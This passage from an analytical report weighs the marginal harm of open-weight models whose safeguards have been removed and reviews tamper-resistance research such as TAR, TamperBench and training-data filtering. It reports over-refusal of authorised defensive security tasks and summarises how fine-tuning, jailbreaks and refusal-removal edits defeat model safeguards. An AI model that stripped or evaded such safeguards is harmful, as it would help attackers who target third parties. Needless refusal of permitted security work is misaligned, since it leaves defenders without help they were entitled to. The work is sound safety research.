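If *d*, the chance that investigators confirm one of these models was used in a harmful case, is 1 in 100, there is still about a 5% chance that none of 300 such cases would be confirmed. If *d* is 1 in 2, the chance that none would be confirmed is only about 3% after just five cases. Finding no confirmed cases would therefore be good evidence that harm is rare only if investigators usually recognised these models. Nobody has measured *d*, but it is probably low for offline use.

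A low *d* doesn't support alarm either. It means that many cases could have gone unnoticed, but the public record would look the same if there had been none. Someone who argues that hidden harm is widespread needs other evidence, such as the forum posts, which are stronger evidence of interest and opportunity than of crimes.

Better records would help more than further argument about the lack of reported cases. Police examiners who already search seized computers could note which model files they find and whether the models' safeguards have been removed. Even a few hundred such examinations, including those that found no model, would give a first estimate of how often offenders have these models. Saved conversations could show whether the offenders used them in the crime.

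## Whether safety-removed models add to the harm

The marginal harm of a safety-removed model is the harm that would not have happened without it. Someone who commits a crime with such a model might have committed it anyway, using a search engine, an ordinary chatbot or advice from other people. Records of individual cases rarely reveal marginal harm, because they don't show what the offender would have done without the model.

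The idea of marginal risk became prominent in debates about open-weight models in 2024, when Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a framework for judging it. Under the framework, anyone who warns of a threat should first describe how people already carry it out without open models and which defences exist, then show what the models change. The researchers concluded that most earlier misuse studies had not gathered enough evidence to do this. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) applied the same idea in a report that July, which advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not yet restrict them. Both documents are now mostly of historical interest, since the open models of 2024 were far weaker than today's and Heretic did not exist.

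The argument that safety-removed models add to the harm has four premises:

1. People with harmful aims can get an altered model that is capable enough for their purpose.
2. It helps them more than search engines, models with safeguards or human contacts would.
3. That help was what they lacked.
4. The added harm outweighs the benefits.

A simple formula for the added harm combines the first three:

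*n* × *a* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *h*

Here *n* is the number of people who want to cause a given kind of harm, and *a* is the share of them who get a capable enough altered model. Their chance of success is *p*₀ without the model and *p*₁ with it, and *h* is the harm from each success. If 10,000 people want to commit a fraud, a tenth of them get the model, and it raises their chance of success from 2% to 3%, there will be 10 extra frauds. If the model can't supply what they lacked, *p*₁ equals *p*₀ and the added harm is zero, however many copies are in circulation.

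Those numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. Still, the formula helps explain why people who study different crimes disagree. Fraud has many offenders and modest harm per case, so a real effect might show up in crime figures. For mass-casualty attacks, *n* is tiny and *h* is enormous, so even an unmeasurably small rise in the chance of success could matter.

Without a safety-removed model, an offender could still use other means, including the original open-weight model with its refusals intact. Much of the evidence concerns open-weight models in general, so it bears on whether publishing weights adds to the harm. Removing refusals might add much less than publishing the weights does.

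### Access to a capable model

Altered models are easy to get, but it is less clear how capable they are. The best measurements concern cyberattacks. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compared two leading open-weight models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, with closed ones. AISI looked for closed models that performed about as well as each of them, then counted the months between the release dates.

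AISI used two kinds of test. The first was 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from those suited to a data analyst with little knowledge of security to those suited to experts with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The second was a set of simulated networks for the model to attack on its own. The main network has about 20 machines and an attack route of 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The closed models in the table are Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT.

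| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | below Sonnet 4.5 | over 7 months |

AISI puts the gap at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The newer range describes GLM-5.2, the better of the two open models, since DeepSeek V4-Pro was further behind on the simulated network. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6.

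The simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that does well on them might fail against a well-defended company. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence than the results from the short tasks because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. But AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so it has probably underestimated them slightly. It warns against applying the results to anything other than cyberattacks.

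Both open-weight and closed models have since improved. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored 160 on an index of cyber ability from the research group Epoch AI, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), or six to seven months behind. Epoch's method differs from AISI's and some of its scores come from only a few tests, so these results don't establish that the gap has widened since July. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both of these closed OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

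An attacker who can't get past a closed model's safeguards may find an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 more useful, even with a gap of several months. AISI switched off the cyber safeguards on the Astra models for its December tests. AISI and CAISI did the same with the American models they compared with Kimi K3 in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), but the public gets those models with their safeguards on. In that comparison, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average on the 32-step network, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and completed the attack in one of 10 attempts.

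How capable a model has to be depends on the task. Small models can already write a convincing fraudulent email, but finding a way into a modern browser is much harder. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes experiments in which GLM-5.3 built a working attack on Firefox for about $1,000 of computing. The model worked backwards from security fixes that Firefox's developer, Mozilla, had published but not yet delivered to users.

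GLM-5.3 is too large for most home computers. It has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, so its weights would take up about 160 GB even at 4 bits each. Someone who uses only an ordinary home computer therefore has to run a weaker altered model. Many altered models on Hugging Face are far smaller, and AISI's results don't apply to them. However, people who will pay for hosting can get a strong altered model. The startup Abliteration sells access to an altered GLM-5.3 on its own servers, and a well-funded group can rent the hardware to run one itself.

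### Compared with models that still have safeguards

AISI tested the open models without altering them, and the models' refusals barely hindered the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined a task, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions), but this didn't delay the tests for long. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks either.

Researchers at Anthropic found much the same with GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this comparison, but the result for GLM-5.3 fits AISI's experience with GLM-5.2.

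These findings support the claim that attackers can get capable models but weaken the claim that removing refusals makes much difference. If the original model will already help with hacking, a copy without refusals adds little beyond convenience. Most of the added risk would then come from the developer's decision to publish a capable model with weak safeguards.

#### The Tech Against Terrorism pilot

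In its pilot test, Tech Against Terrorism compared 27 models with one another and with web search. An automated agent searched the web for the same information requested from the models and gathered what a competent person could find in a similar time. The graders then judged how far each model's answer went beyond what the agent had found.

About a third of the almost 2,500 answers gave usable help beyond what the search found. The models refused outright in 57% of cases. In another 15%, they refused at first but then supplied the content. Presenting a request as research raised compliance from 17% to 42%, although the technical content was the same.

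Most of this help must have come from models with their safeguards intact, because only two of the 27 were altered builds. If each model received the same number of requests, the altered builds gave about 185 of the answers. About 830 answers, a third of the total, were useful. Even if every answer from the altered builds was useful, at least 645 useful answers came from the other 25 models, or about 28% of their answers.

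Adam Hadley, Tech Against Terrorism's executive director, reports that 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond public sources. At least 13 of those 15 had not been stripped of their safeguards. One such answer was enough to count a model, so the figure doesn't show how reliably any of them would help.

The same figures offer one way to estimate what removing safeguards adds. The 25 other models refused about 61% of requests outright, while the altered builds refused at most 11%. Removal should matter most on topics that models usually refuse. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about edged weapons or obtaining firearms. Someone asking about explosives therefore has more to gain from an altered copy, if the original model learned the answer in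 training.

The pilot probably understates what a persistent user could get, since it allowed no follow-up questions. It was also only in English and covered 26 of 151 kinds of misuse. But if the search used for comparison was weak, the models would look more helpful than they are, and nobody tried to act on the answers. Hadley uses the results to argue for tougher testing before release, and Tech Against Terrorism offers to help developers with it. It would be useful for a group with no stake in the benchmark to repeat the comparison.

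#### Skill, secrecy and human contacts

Users of an altered model also don't have to get past safeguards themselves. Financial Times reporters, in an article republished by The Irish Times, note that technically skilled groups have defeated the safeguards of the most advanced closed models, whereas people with little expertise can use altered models from the internet. Removal may therefore help unskilled people most, and they are also the least likely to notice when the model is wrong.

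None of these tests compares a model with human contacts. An experienced accomplice can spot a mistake, obtain materials and stay calm when something goes wrong, which a model can't do. But anyone who looks for an accomplice may find an informant instead, and the operator of a hosted chatbot may keep logs. A safety-removed model run at home can answer follow-up questions in private without refusing. An unaltered open-weight model offers the same privacy, so removal adds to the harm only when the original would have refused.

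### Whether help was what people lacked

Better advice helps an attacker only if a lack of knowledge was holding them back. Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, argues that a lack of capability has limited mass-casualty attacks more than a lack of motivation, because planning an attack takes special knowledge that wanting to cause mass harm does not. If so, a model that supplies expertise could remove the main obstacle.

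In *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) expect generative AI to make terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do. They sort 19 features that attract terrorists to a technology, drawn from two existing lists, into capability, availability and effect. Language models do well on availability because they are cheap, widespread and easy to use. They also speed up some work, such as producing propaganda and researching targets.

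Glazzard and colleagues are much more doubtful about the effect. Terrorists could already research targets from a laptop. More propaganda may not bring in more recruits, because people ignore most of what they see and radicalisation depends heavily on personal relationships. Terrorists tend to attack with whatever is cheap and close at hand, such as knives and vehicles. Al-Qa'ida invested in chemical and biological weapons for years without demonstrating a serious operational capability. Making and deploying such weapons is difficult, and a model's written answer removes only part of that difficulty.

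They also cite an unpublished paper by Thomas Hegghammer, who observes that jihadis appear not to be using generative AI at present and attributes this to a lack of operational need. This is the most direct evidence against the idea that terrorists were held back by not having a model's help, though it covers only one movement at one time. Tech Against Terrorism's tracker shows that some attackers use AI, but not whether they would have failed without it.

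Hadley accepts most of this reasoning but reaches a different conclusion. If terrorists want tools that are accessible, cheap, simple, adaptable and hard to detect, an altered model on a private computer meets nearly every requirement.

That is a good reason to expect terrorists to adopt such models, but it doesn't show that the models would make them more dangerous, since a paper notebook would meet most of the same requirements. Glazzard and colleagues also point out that nobody has tested either list of features against evidence, so a high score may not even predict adoption well.

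Hadley has a better argument about lone individuals. Over a long conversation, a model might correct a misunderstanding, ease a doubt and treat the plan of someone radicalising alone as a serious project. These small effects could add up, even without one decisive piece of information. Glazzard and colleagues, writing before Hadley, were sceptical of such claims because researchers had yet to show how a chatbot could automate something as messy as radicalisation.

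Both sides have to account for cases like that of Jaswant Singh Chail, whom police arrested at Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021. Chail and a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend had discussed a plan to kill Queen Elizabeth. The case shows that a chatbot can become part of such a plan, but not that Chail would have stayed away from the castle without it. It took place more than a year before llama.cpp appeared, so it is not evidence about the removal of safeguards from models people run at home.

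Other analysts take positions between these two. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts an effect that is "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Broekaert and Clarke, writing for the Hudson Institute, find that AI makes the worst scenarios more severe but only moderately worsens likelier ones, such as propaganda and operational planning. They add that small gains in efficiency can compound over time. Almost all the analysts cited here expect small gains. They disagree about whether enough of them would lead to more attacks, or deadlier ones, and the published cases are too few and described in too little detail to settle the question.

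#### Efficiency in cybercrime

Efficiency gains are a greater concern when the crime is hacking or fraud, because a criminal who can attack ten times as many companies in a week may do more harm without learning anything new. AISI estimates that a long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as the others, but at that price an attacker can afford many failed attempts.

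Glazzard and colleagues say that hostile states and organised criminals could do far more damage with AI than terrorists, although research they cite had found no major change in cybercrime due to AI by May 2026. In early October, Nathan Lambert, a co-author of *The ATOM Report*, wrote that little seemed to have changed more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. But a wave of critical security flaws and reported hacks followed later that autumn.

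In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by that view, though nervously, and concedes that "fine" may have been the wrong word for the costly period of repair ahead. Lambert also points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. To use the Firefox flaw, for example, a criminal would still have to set up a website and get people to visit it. A month later, the National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, some using cheap open models.

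This makes it more likely that AI adds to cybercrime and that open-weight models account for some of the increase, but it gives no reason to single out altered copies. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, recommends a widely accessible database that links AI misuse to malicious activity online. The database would be more useful for this question if it also recorded whether each model's refusals had been removed.

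Overstating the danger can also do harm. Glazzard and colleagues argue that devoting money and attention to imagined catastrophes leaves less for ordinary counterterrorism. They recall that fear of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction helped justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Leaders later warned of devastating cyberattacks by terrorists, but nobody has confidently traced a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation.

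### Benefits claimed for removal

The most practical argument for models that don't refuse comes from security work. Borges, Price and Levinson (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied how often leading models refuse authorised defensive tasks whose wording resembles an attack. The models refused most often when asked to close off a system's weak points, known as system hardening (43.8%), or to analyse malware (34.3%). Telling the model that the user had permission made refusals more likely.

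According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), when its systems were attacked in July 2026, its staff first tried commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the attack commands and malicious code that staff needed to analyse. They switched to GLM-5.2 on their own machines and did in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data, and the passwords and keys it referred to, inside the company.

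However, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 as Z.ai had published it, not an altered copy. The episode is therefore a strong argument for open weights but only a weak one for removing refusals. OpenAI and Anthropic also let organisations register to use their models with the strongest hacking skills, which meets part of the need. But a small company under attack may not have registered, and may not want to send its data to anyone else.

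If unaltered open models are good enough for defenders, they are often good enough for attackers too, so removing their safeguards may help neither side much. Security researchers told NPR, in a report republished by WYSU, that companies using closed models to find and fix their own flaws may still have an advantage over attackers using open models. That advantage depends on how quickly the fixes reach users, which was the weakness in the Firefox experiments.

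Researchers and the police have other uses for altered models. Noam Schwartz, who runs the security company Alice, told NPR that they can help catch criminals, and Samuel Hunter of NCITE said that police might use one to simulate a terrorist plot. A criminal court may need one to summarise evidence accurately. None of these users needs thousands of public copies. Automated tools can remove refusals in minutes, so a laboratory or police force can make its own copy and keep it private. Published copies make it easier for other researchers to repeat a study on exactly the same model, but fewer copies with controlled access could serve that purpose.

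Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, Heretic's developer, argues on political grounds that leaving a few companies to decide what is acceptable creates a "stifling intellectual climate". He also fears that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, existing power structures will become permanent.

The complaint about who decides what models refuse is partly justified. Developers decide, the public has little say, and the needless refusals in security and court work show that developers sometimes choose badly. But people can already choose among American, Chinese and European open-weight models, which differ a great deal in what they refuse. The argument also includes no reason for removing good refusals along with bad ones.

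The claim about power is weaker. The strongest models are closed, and few individuals own the equipment to run the largest open ones. A government or large company can strip the refusals from a model with trillions of parameters and run it at full speed, while a person at home is limited to a much less capable one. Public removal tools are therefore useful to everyone, but they may be most useful to those who already have the most computing power. Lambert argues only that open models provide some balance, which ordinary open-weight models can do with their safeguards intact.

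Nobody has measured these benefits in a way that allows direct comparison with the harms, and the benefits and harms go to different people. A security analyst saves an afternoon, while the harm from a fraud or an attack falls on someone who never chose to use the model. Removal would be easier to accept if producers could limit it to the refusals that obstruct legitimate work, but current methods are much less precise. The edit that stopped a model from needlessly refusing court material also made it nearly four times as likely to comply with harmful requests.

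## Training models to resist tampering

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't prevent people from altering them, but it can try to make this harder. Tamper resistance is the amount of data, computing power and skill that someone needs to restore harmful behaviour while keeping the model useful. The definition includes usefulness because crude retraining can stop a model from refusing requests but also leave it unable to answer anything well.

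If θ stands for the published weights and *a*(θ) for the weights after a tampering attempt *a*, the model's resistance is the cost of the cheapest attempt that works:

*R*(θ) = min *c*(*a*), over all attempts *a* with *H*(*a*(θ)) ≥ *h* and *U*(*a*(θ)) ≥ *u*

Here *c* is cost, *H* is harmfulness and *U* is usefulness. An attempt works if harmfulness reaches *h* and usefulness doesn't fall below *u*.

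A single figure for *R* can't show how well a model resists tampering, because the result depends on the choice of *h* and *u*. A different choice can turn a success into a failure. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) made a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters as harmful as they could, with no limit on the damage to its other abilities. Its accuracy on a test of knowledge and reasoning fell from 59% to 18%. A tester who ignored usefulness would call that a successful attack, though few attackers would want the resulting model.

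Casper and colleagues point out that researchers measure the amount of tampering in tokens, training steps, computing or effort, and there is no agreed way to convert one into another. An attack may need very little computing but require a collection of expert documents that few people could assemble.

No one can test every possible way of tampering either, so even after a hundred failed attempts, an easier or cleverer one might still work. A single success does put an upper limit on *R*.

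### Training against simulated tampering

Under one approach, the developer simulates tampering during safety training and adjusts the model until the simulated attacks achieve little. The developer looks for weights θ that make this quantity as small as possible:

max *H*(*a*(θ)) + λ · *L*(θ), with the maximum over all *a* in *A*

*A* is the set of tampering attempts that the developer considers. The maximum is taken over the harm each attempt produces, so a model that resists nine attacks still scores badly if the tenth succeeds. *L*(θ) is the model's error on ordinary tasks before tampering, and λ sets how heavily that error counts. If λ is too small, training may produce a model that resists tampering because it can hardly do anything, whereas if λ is too large, the model stays useful but gains little protection.

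Training repeats a short cycle. The program copies the model, trains the copy briefly on harmful examples and measures how harmful it has become. It then works out which small change to the original would have left the copy less harmful, and makes that change alongside ordinary training. Because every cycle includes a simulated attack, the method uses a lot of computing power, and the attacks have to be short.

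Tamirisa and colleagues published TAR, the best-known version, in 2024. That December, Qi and colleagues retested TAR and a related defence under slightly different conditions. *A Few Steps Further*, a 2026 review of 15 such defences by Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, reports that changing the random seed, the training software or the examples was enough to overturn conclusions from the original evaluations.

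Most of the 15 are newer than TAR, but Zloczower and colleagues argue that they share its weakness. Some defences aim to keep the model refusing after an attack, while others aim to make it useless if anyone trains it on harmful examples. Either way, the developer prepares for a limited attacker, such as one who trains for a few steps or makes only small changes to the weights. In the formula, the protection covers *A*, and an attacker can do something outside *A*. The developer also commits to a defence at release, and the attacker can then decide how long to train.

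To test this argument, Zloczower and colleagues applied six of the defences to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They attacked each defended model by training it for longer than usual at three different training speeds, for a total of 72 runs. An automated judge scored harmfulness from 0 to 1.

All 72 models were more harmful after the attack than before it, by 0.372 on average. On Llama 3.1 at the fastest speed, the six defended models finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528. The attack doesn't always reduce a model's general ability. One defended Llama 2 model's harmfulness score rose from 0.013 to 0.393 while its score on general tests rose from 0.451 to 0.537.

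Some increases were tiny, and one defence held on one model, Zephyr, where harmfulness never passed 0.069. But even before any attack, the defended model scored only 0.425 on the general tests, compared with 0.664 for the ordinary Zephyr. The longest attack was only three passes over 9,000 examples, so a longer one might still defeat the defence. Zloczower and colleagues ran each combination once, so individual results are less certain than the overall pattern.

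### TamperBench

Studies of single defences are hard to compare because each uses its own attacks and measures. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to put many models through the same tests. They used it on 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with up to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of one Llama model to which other researchers had added defences.

The benchmark covered nine kinds of tampering. Two retrain the model on harmless data, as a company might when adapting it to its own work. Six retrain it on harmful examples in various forms, and one disturbs the model's internal signals while it runs. For each model and kind of tampering, an automatic search made 40 attempts with different settings. Hossain and colleagues then took the most harmful result among the attempts that lowered the model's score on the knowledge and reasoning test by no more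 than a tenth.

The harm score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects whether a reply complies and how specific and convincing it is. For each of the 21 models, at least one kind of tampering produced a score above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Greater size didn't protect models in a smaller trial, where those with 32 and 70 billion parameters reached 0.86 and 0.93 under an attack that took their 8-billion-parameter relatives to 0.81 and 0.83.

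The table compares the ordinary Llama model with two of its defended versions. CRL trains the model so that its internal signals for harmful content differ sharply from those for harmless content.

| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Worst harm score after tampering | Knowledge and reasoning score before tampering |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 0.88 | about 0.45 |
| CRL | 0.87 | about 0.45 |
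| TAR | 0.76 | about 0.18 |

TAR was the only one of the five methods to noticeably lower the worst harm score, but the model lost more than half its score on the usefulness test. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers. CRL did better against accidental loss of safeguards. After retraining on harmless data, the model trained with CRL had an average harm score of 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model.

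Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to each of three models. With four of them (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD), average harm after malicious tampering was within 0.04 of the figure for the undefended model on the two models that already had chat training. Two more, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' usefulness scores from around 0.4 to below 0.1, and average harm still reached at least 0.70. TAR lowered average harm from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

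None of the benchmark's nine kinds of tampering makes the permanent weight edit that Heretic automates. One of the five defended Llama models was trained against a simulated version of that edit, but the benchmark doesn't measure how well it resists the real one. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers across the field have mostly studied retraining and paid much less attention to merging, compression and direct edits. This is a serious gap for safety-removed models because so many of their producers now use Heretic.

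#### Thousands of steps or several hundred

Researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands of training steps or tens of thousands of harmful examples. The best result that outside testers have confirmed is only several hundred steps, according to Casper and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues.

Both numbers can be accurate. *R* is a minimum over attacks, so it can only stay the same or fall as more attacks are included. A defence's inventors usually report how long it lasts against a few fixed attacks, often similar to the ones used in training. Outside testers look for any setting that breaks it. A model may withstand 5,000 steps of one kind of training but only 300 of another.

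TamperBench includes a small demonstration of how a weak test can make a defence look successful. Hossain and colleagues tuned two defences, one of them Booster, against a deliberately weak attack that lasted at most 64 steps and used data that was only 2% harmful. The tuned version of Booster lowered the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one Qwen model. Against the full-strength attack, no version of either defence kept the score below 0.82.

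Steps are also a poor unit for measuring an attack unless the amount and kind of data are given. A step is one adjustment of the weights after the program has read a batch of examples, and the batch can be any size. In the attacks by Zloczower and colleagues, a step covered eight question-and-answer pairs. In another group's long test of filtered models, it covered roughly 30,000 tokens of scientific text.

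### Removing dangerous material before training

The other approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the beginning. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known public test of this. Researchers from EleutherAI, the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on filtered text.

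Their filter had up to two stages. The first checked documents against a list of technical terms related to biological threats and kept those with fewer than two of the terms, more than 90% of the total. In the two-stage version, a small language model then selected which of the rest to discard, using less than 1% of the computing needed to train the main model. The stricter version skipped the second stage and discarded everything the list had caught, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9% in a shorter final phase.

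O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with multiple-choice questions about biology that is relevant to threats but not dangerous in itself. Some questions could be answered without knowing the biology (always choosing the longest answer scored 46%), so they discarded the ones that other models could guess from the options alone. On a harder version, in which the model never saw the options side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not decline.

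The filtered models then went through up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. They withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models whose defences had been added after training. Retraining on harmless, unrelated text didn't bring the knowledge back, but it quickly disabled circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal signals when it processes harmful content. The filtered models' one weak spot was that disturbing their internal signals raised their scores on the multiple-choice questions, though not on the harder version.

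The models were small by current standards and had no chat training. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training them once the unfiltered one could answer half the questions on the standard test. They warn that a stronger attack than theirs may exist.

#### Why missing knowledge is harder to restore

Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests that it can already answer. O'Brien and colleagues cite research describing such late training as a thin "wrapper" around abilities that stay intact. Removing the wrapper takes little information, because a model retrained to comply with a few kinds of harmful request will usually comply with others, and the person retraining it doesn't need to know any of the answers.

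Facts don't generalise in this way. A model that learns how one virus spreads hasn't learned how to grow another, so someone has to supply each missing fact. In a statement from the University of Oxford (2025), Casper said the filtered model had no basis for acquiring dangerous abilities, even after further training.

The computing is still cheap. The longest attack on the filtered models took about 17 hours on two data-centre graphics cards, which would cost around $100 at an illustrative rental price of $3 per card per hour. The documents cost much more. Researchers had spent more than $200,000 on the collection that O'Brien and colleagues used and its tests, and that collection was harmless enough to share with registered users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a comparable set of fine-tuning data might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help, but they acknowledge that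 nobody knows how good the documents would have to be.

Rathi and Radford (2026) also found evidence for filtering in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, where they tried to keep medical knowledge out of models while preserving knowledge of biology. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which spares the harmless parts of a mixed page. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent figure was about one thirtieth. The effect grew with model size, and the filtered models were ten times as resistant to retraining as models with a leading defence added after training. These results provide independent support for filtering, because Casper is an author of *Deep Ignorance*, TamperBench and the survey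 of open problems, but Rathi and Radford are a separate team.

#### OpenAI's less encouraging result

OpenAI's filtering of biology data for gpt-oss had much less effect. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability that was trained on the full biology datasets. The researchers trained both models to stop refusing so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models knew. gpt-oss scored about as well on biology as its general ability would predict, whereas effective filtering should have lowered its score.

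OpenAI used an existing filter for hazardous content and halved several biology datasets, while the *Deep Ignorance* filters discarded nearly everything that looked relevant. A fact that appears in many documents will often survive the loss of half of them. Comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini is also imprecise, because the models differ in more than their biology data. OpenAI's researchers add that attackers might gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology, since it doesn't seem to be missing much. They didn't test what would happen if someone gave the model the documents that had been removed.

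### Where filtering fails

A filtered model can still use dangerous knowledge supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with a particular scientific abstract at hand. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking made the models worse at this, so it complements filtering. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

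How serious this is depends on what the user already has. Someone who can find the right paper could read it without a model, so the model may add little. But a model that can search the web might find and explain papers the user would never have found. Casper and colleagues suspect that a model that lacks knowledge of a subject will search for it badly, as human novices do, but they know of no test of this in large models. O'Brien has since warned that companies are treating filtering as a robust solution. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a time and then fail as models get better at reasoning about material they are given.

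Some knowledge is too general to remove. Anthropic ran a filtering experiment in which a program scored every training document for harmfulness and discarded those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the model safer but less useful, and Anthropic's researchers leave open how far a developer can gain safety without losing usefulness when general scientific skill serves both honest and malicious users. This is even harder in computer security, because a model that can find flaws to fix can also find flaws to exploit, and both skills rest on ordinary programming. Filtering therefore suits narrow scientific subjects much better than hacking or fraud, where the evidence that criminals use open-weight models is strongest.

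Filtering training data also does little to prevent behaviour that requires no special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues examined another project's models, trained on data filtered to remove toxic and generally harmful text, and found that they didn't consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered ones. They attribute this to the fact that precise knowledge comes from a small number of documents, while rudeness or compliance with criminal requests can arise from almost any training data. A producer can also remove refusals from a filtered model as easily as from any other, though the resulting copy will still lack knowledge of the filtered subject.

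Even for narrow subjects, the filter has to find nearly all the relevant text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English pages, learned some French from phrases quoted in them. Larger models learn more from fewer examples, so a few missed documents may matter more in future. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) calls good labelling at scale the critical challenge and pursues a different method. This method steers dangerous knowledge into a designated part of the model during training, so the developer can delete that part before release. The paper cites experiments in which this kind of method still worked when the developer had identified only half the harmful samples.

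*DETER* (2026) also acts during the main training, by suppressing what the model learns about a subject. It measures success by how much retraining the model needs to match an unfiltered one. This comes closer to measuring the effort needed to undo the protection than counting the retraining steps it survives.

O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on false information about biological threats, hoping to confuse anyone who tried to restore the accurate information. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores on the test, perhaps because the fake documents still made the models more familiar with the vocabulary.

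#### Could an ignorant model miss malicious use?

Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago's business school, raises a different objection in The Irish Times. He doubts that leaving harmful data out of training makes a model well behaved. A model that has never seen dangerous material might be "naive" and fail to notice that someone is using it maliciously.

Rathi and Radford cite two studies that support him, in which models that had seen less toxic text were harder to train to respond properly to toxic requests. But their own filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered models did. The distinction between knowledge and behaviour may again explain the different results. A model may need to have seen abuse to recognise it, but may be able to tell that a question is about medicine without knowing the answer.

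Ethayarajh's worry applies mainly to the developer's original model, which might help assemble a harmful plan from documents that each look harmless. It matters less for a copy with its safeguards removed, because that copy will answer even if it recognises malicious use.

### What partial resistance is worth

One skilled person can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model and publish the result, and repackagers will then convert it for home computers. Even a modest obstacle would stop many attackers if each had to defeat it personally, but they can download the modified model instead.

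Suppose that *m* people are able to defeat a safeguard, and that each has an independent chance *q* of doing so and publishing the result. The chance that at least one does is:

1 − (1 − *q*)^*m*

If 500 such people each have a 1% chance of releasing a public copy, at least one release is almost certain (over 99%). A defence that cuts each person's chance to a tenth lowers the overall chance to about 39%, and one that cuts it to a hundredth lowers it to about 5%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a defence that only doubles the effort would do almost nothing against a large community of hobbyists. 10a Labs has counted more than a thousand producers.

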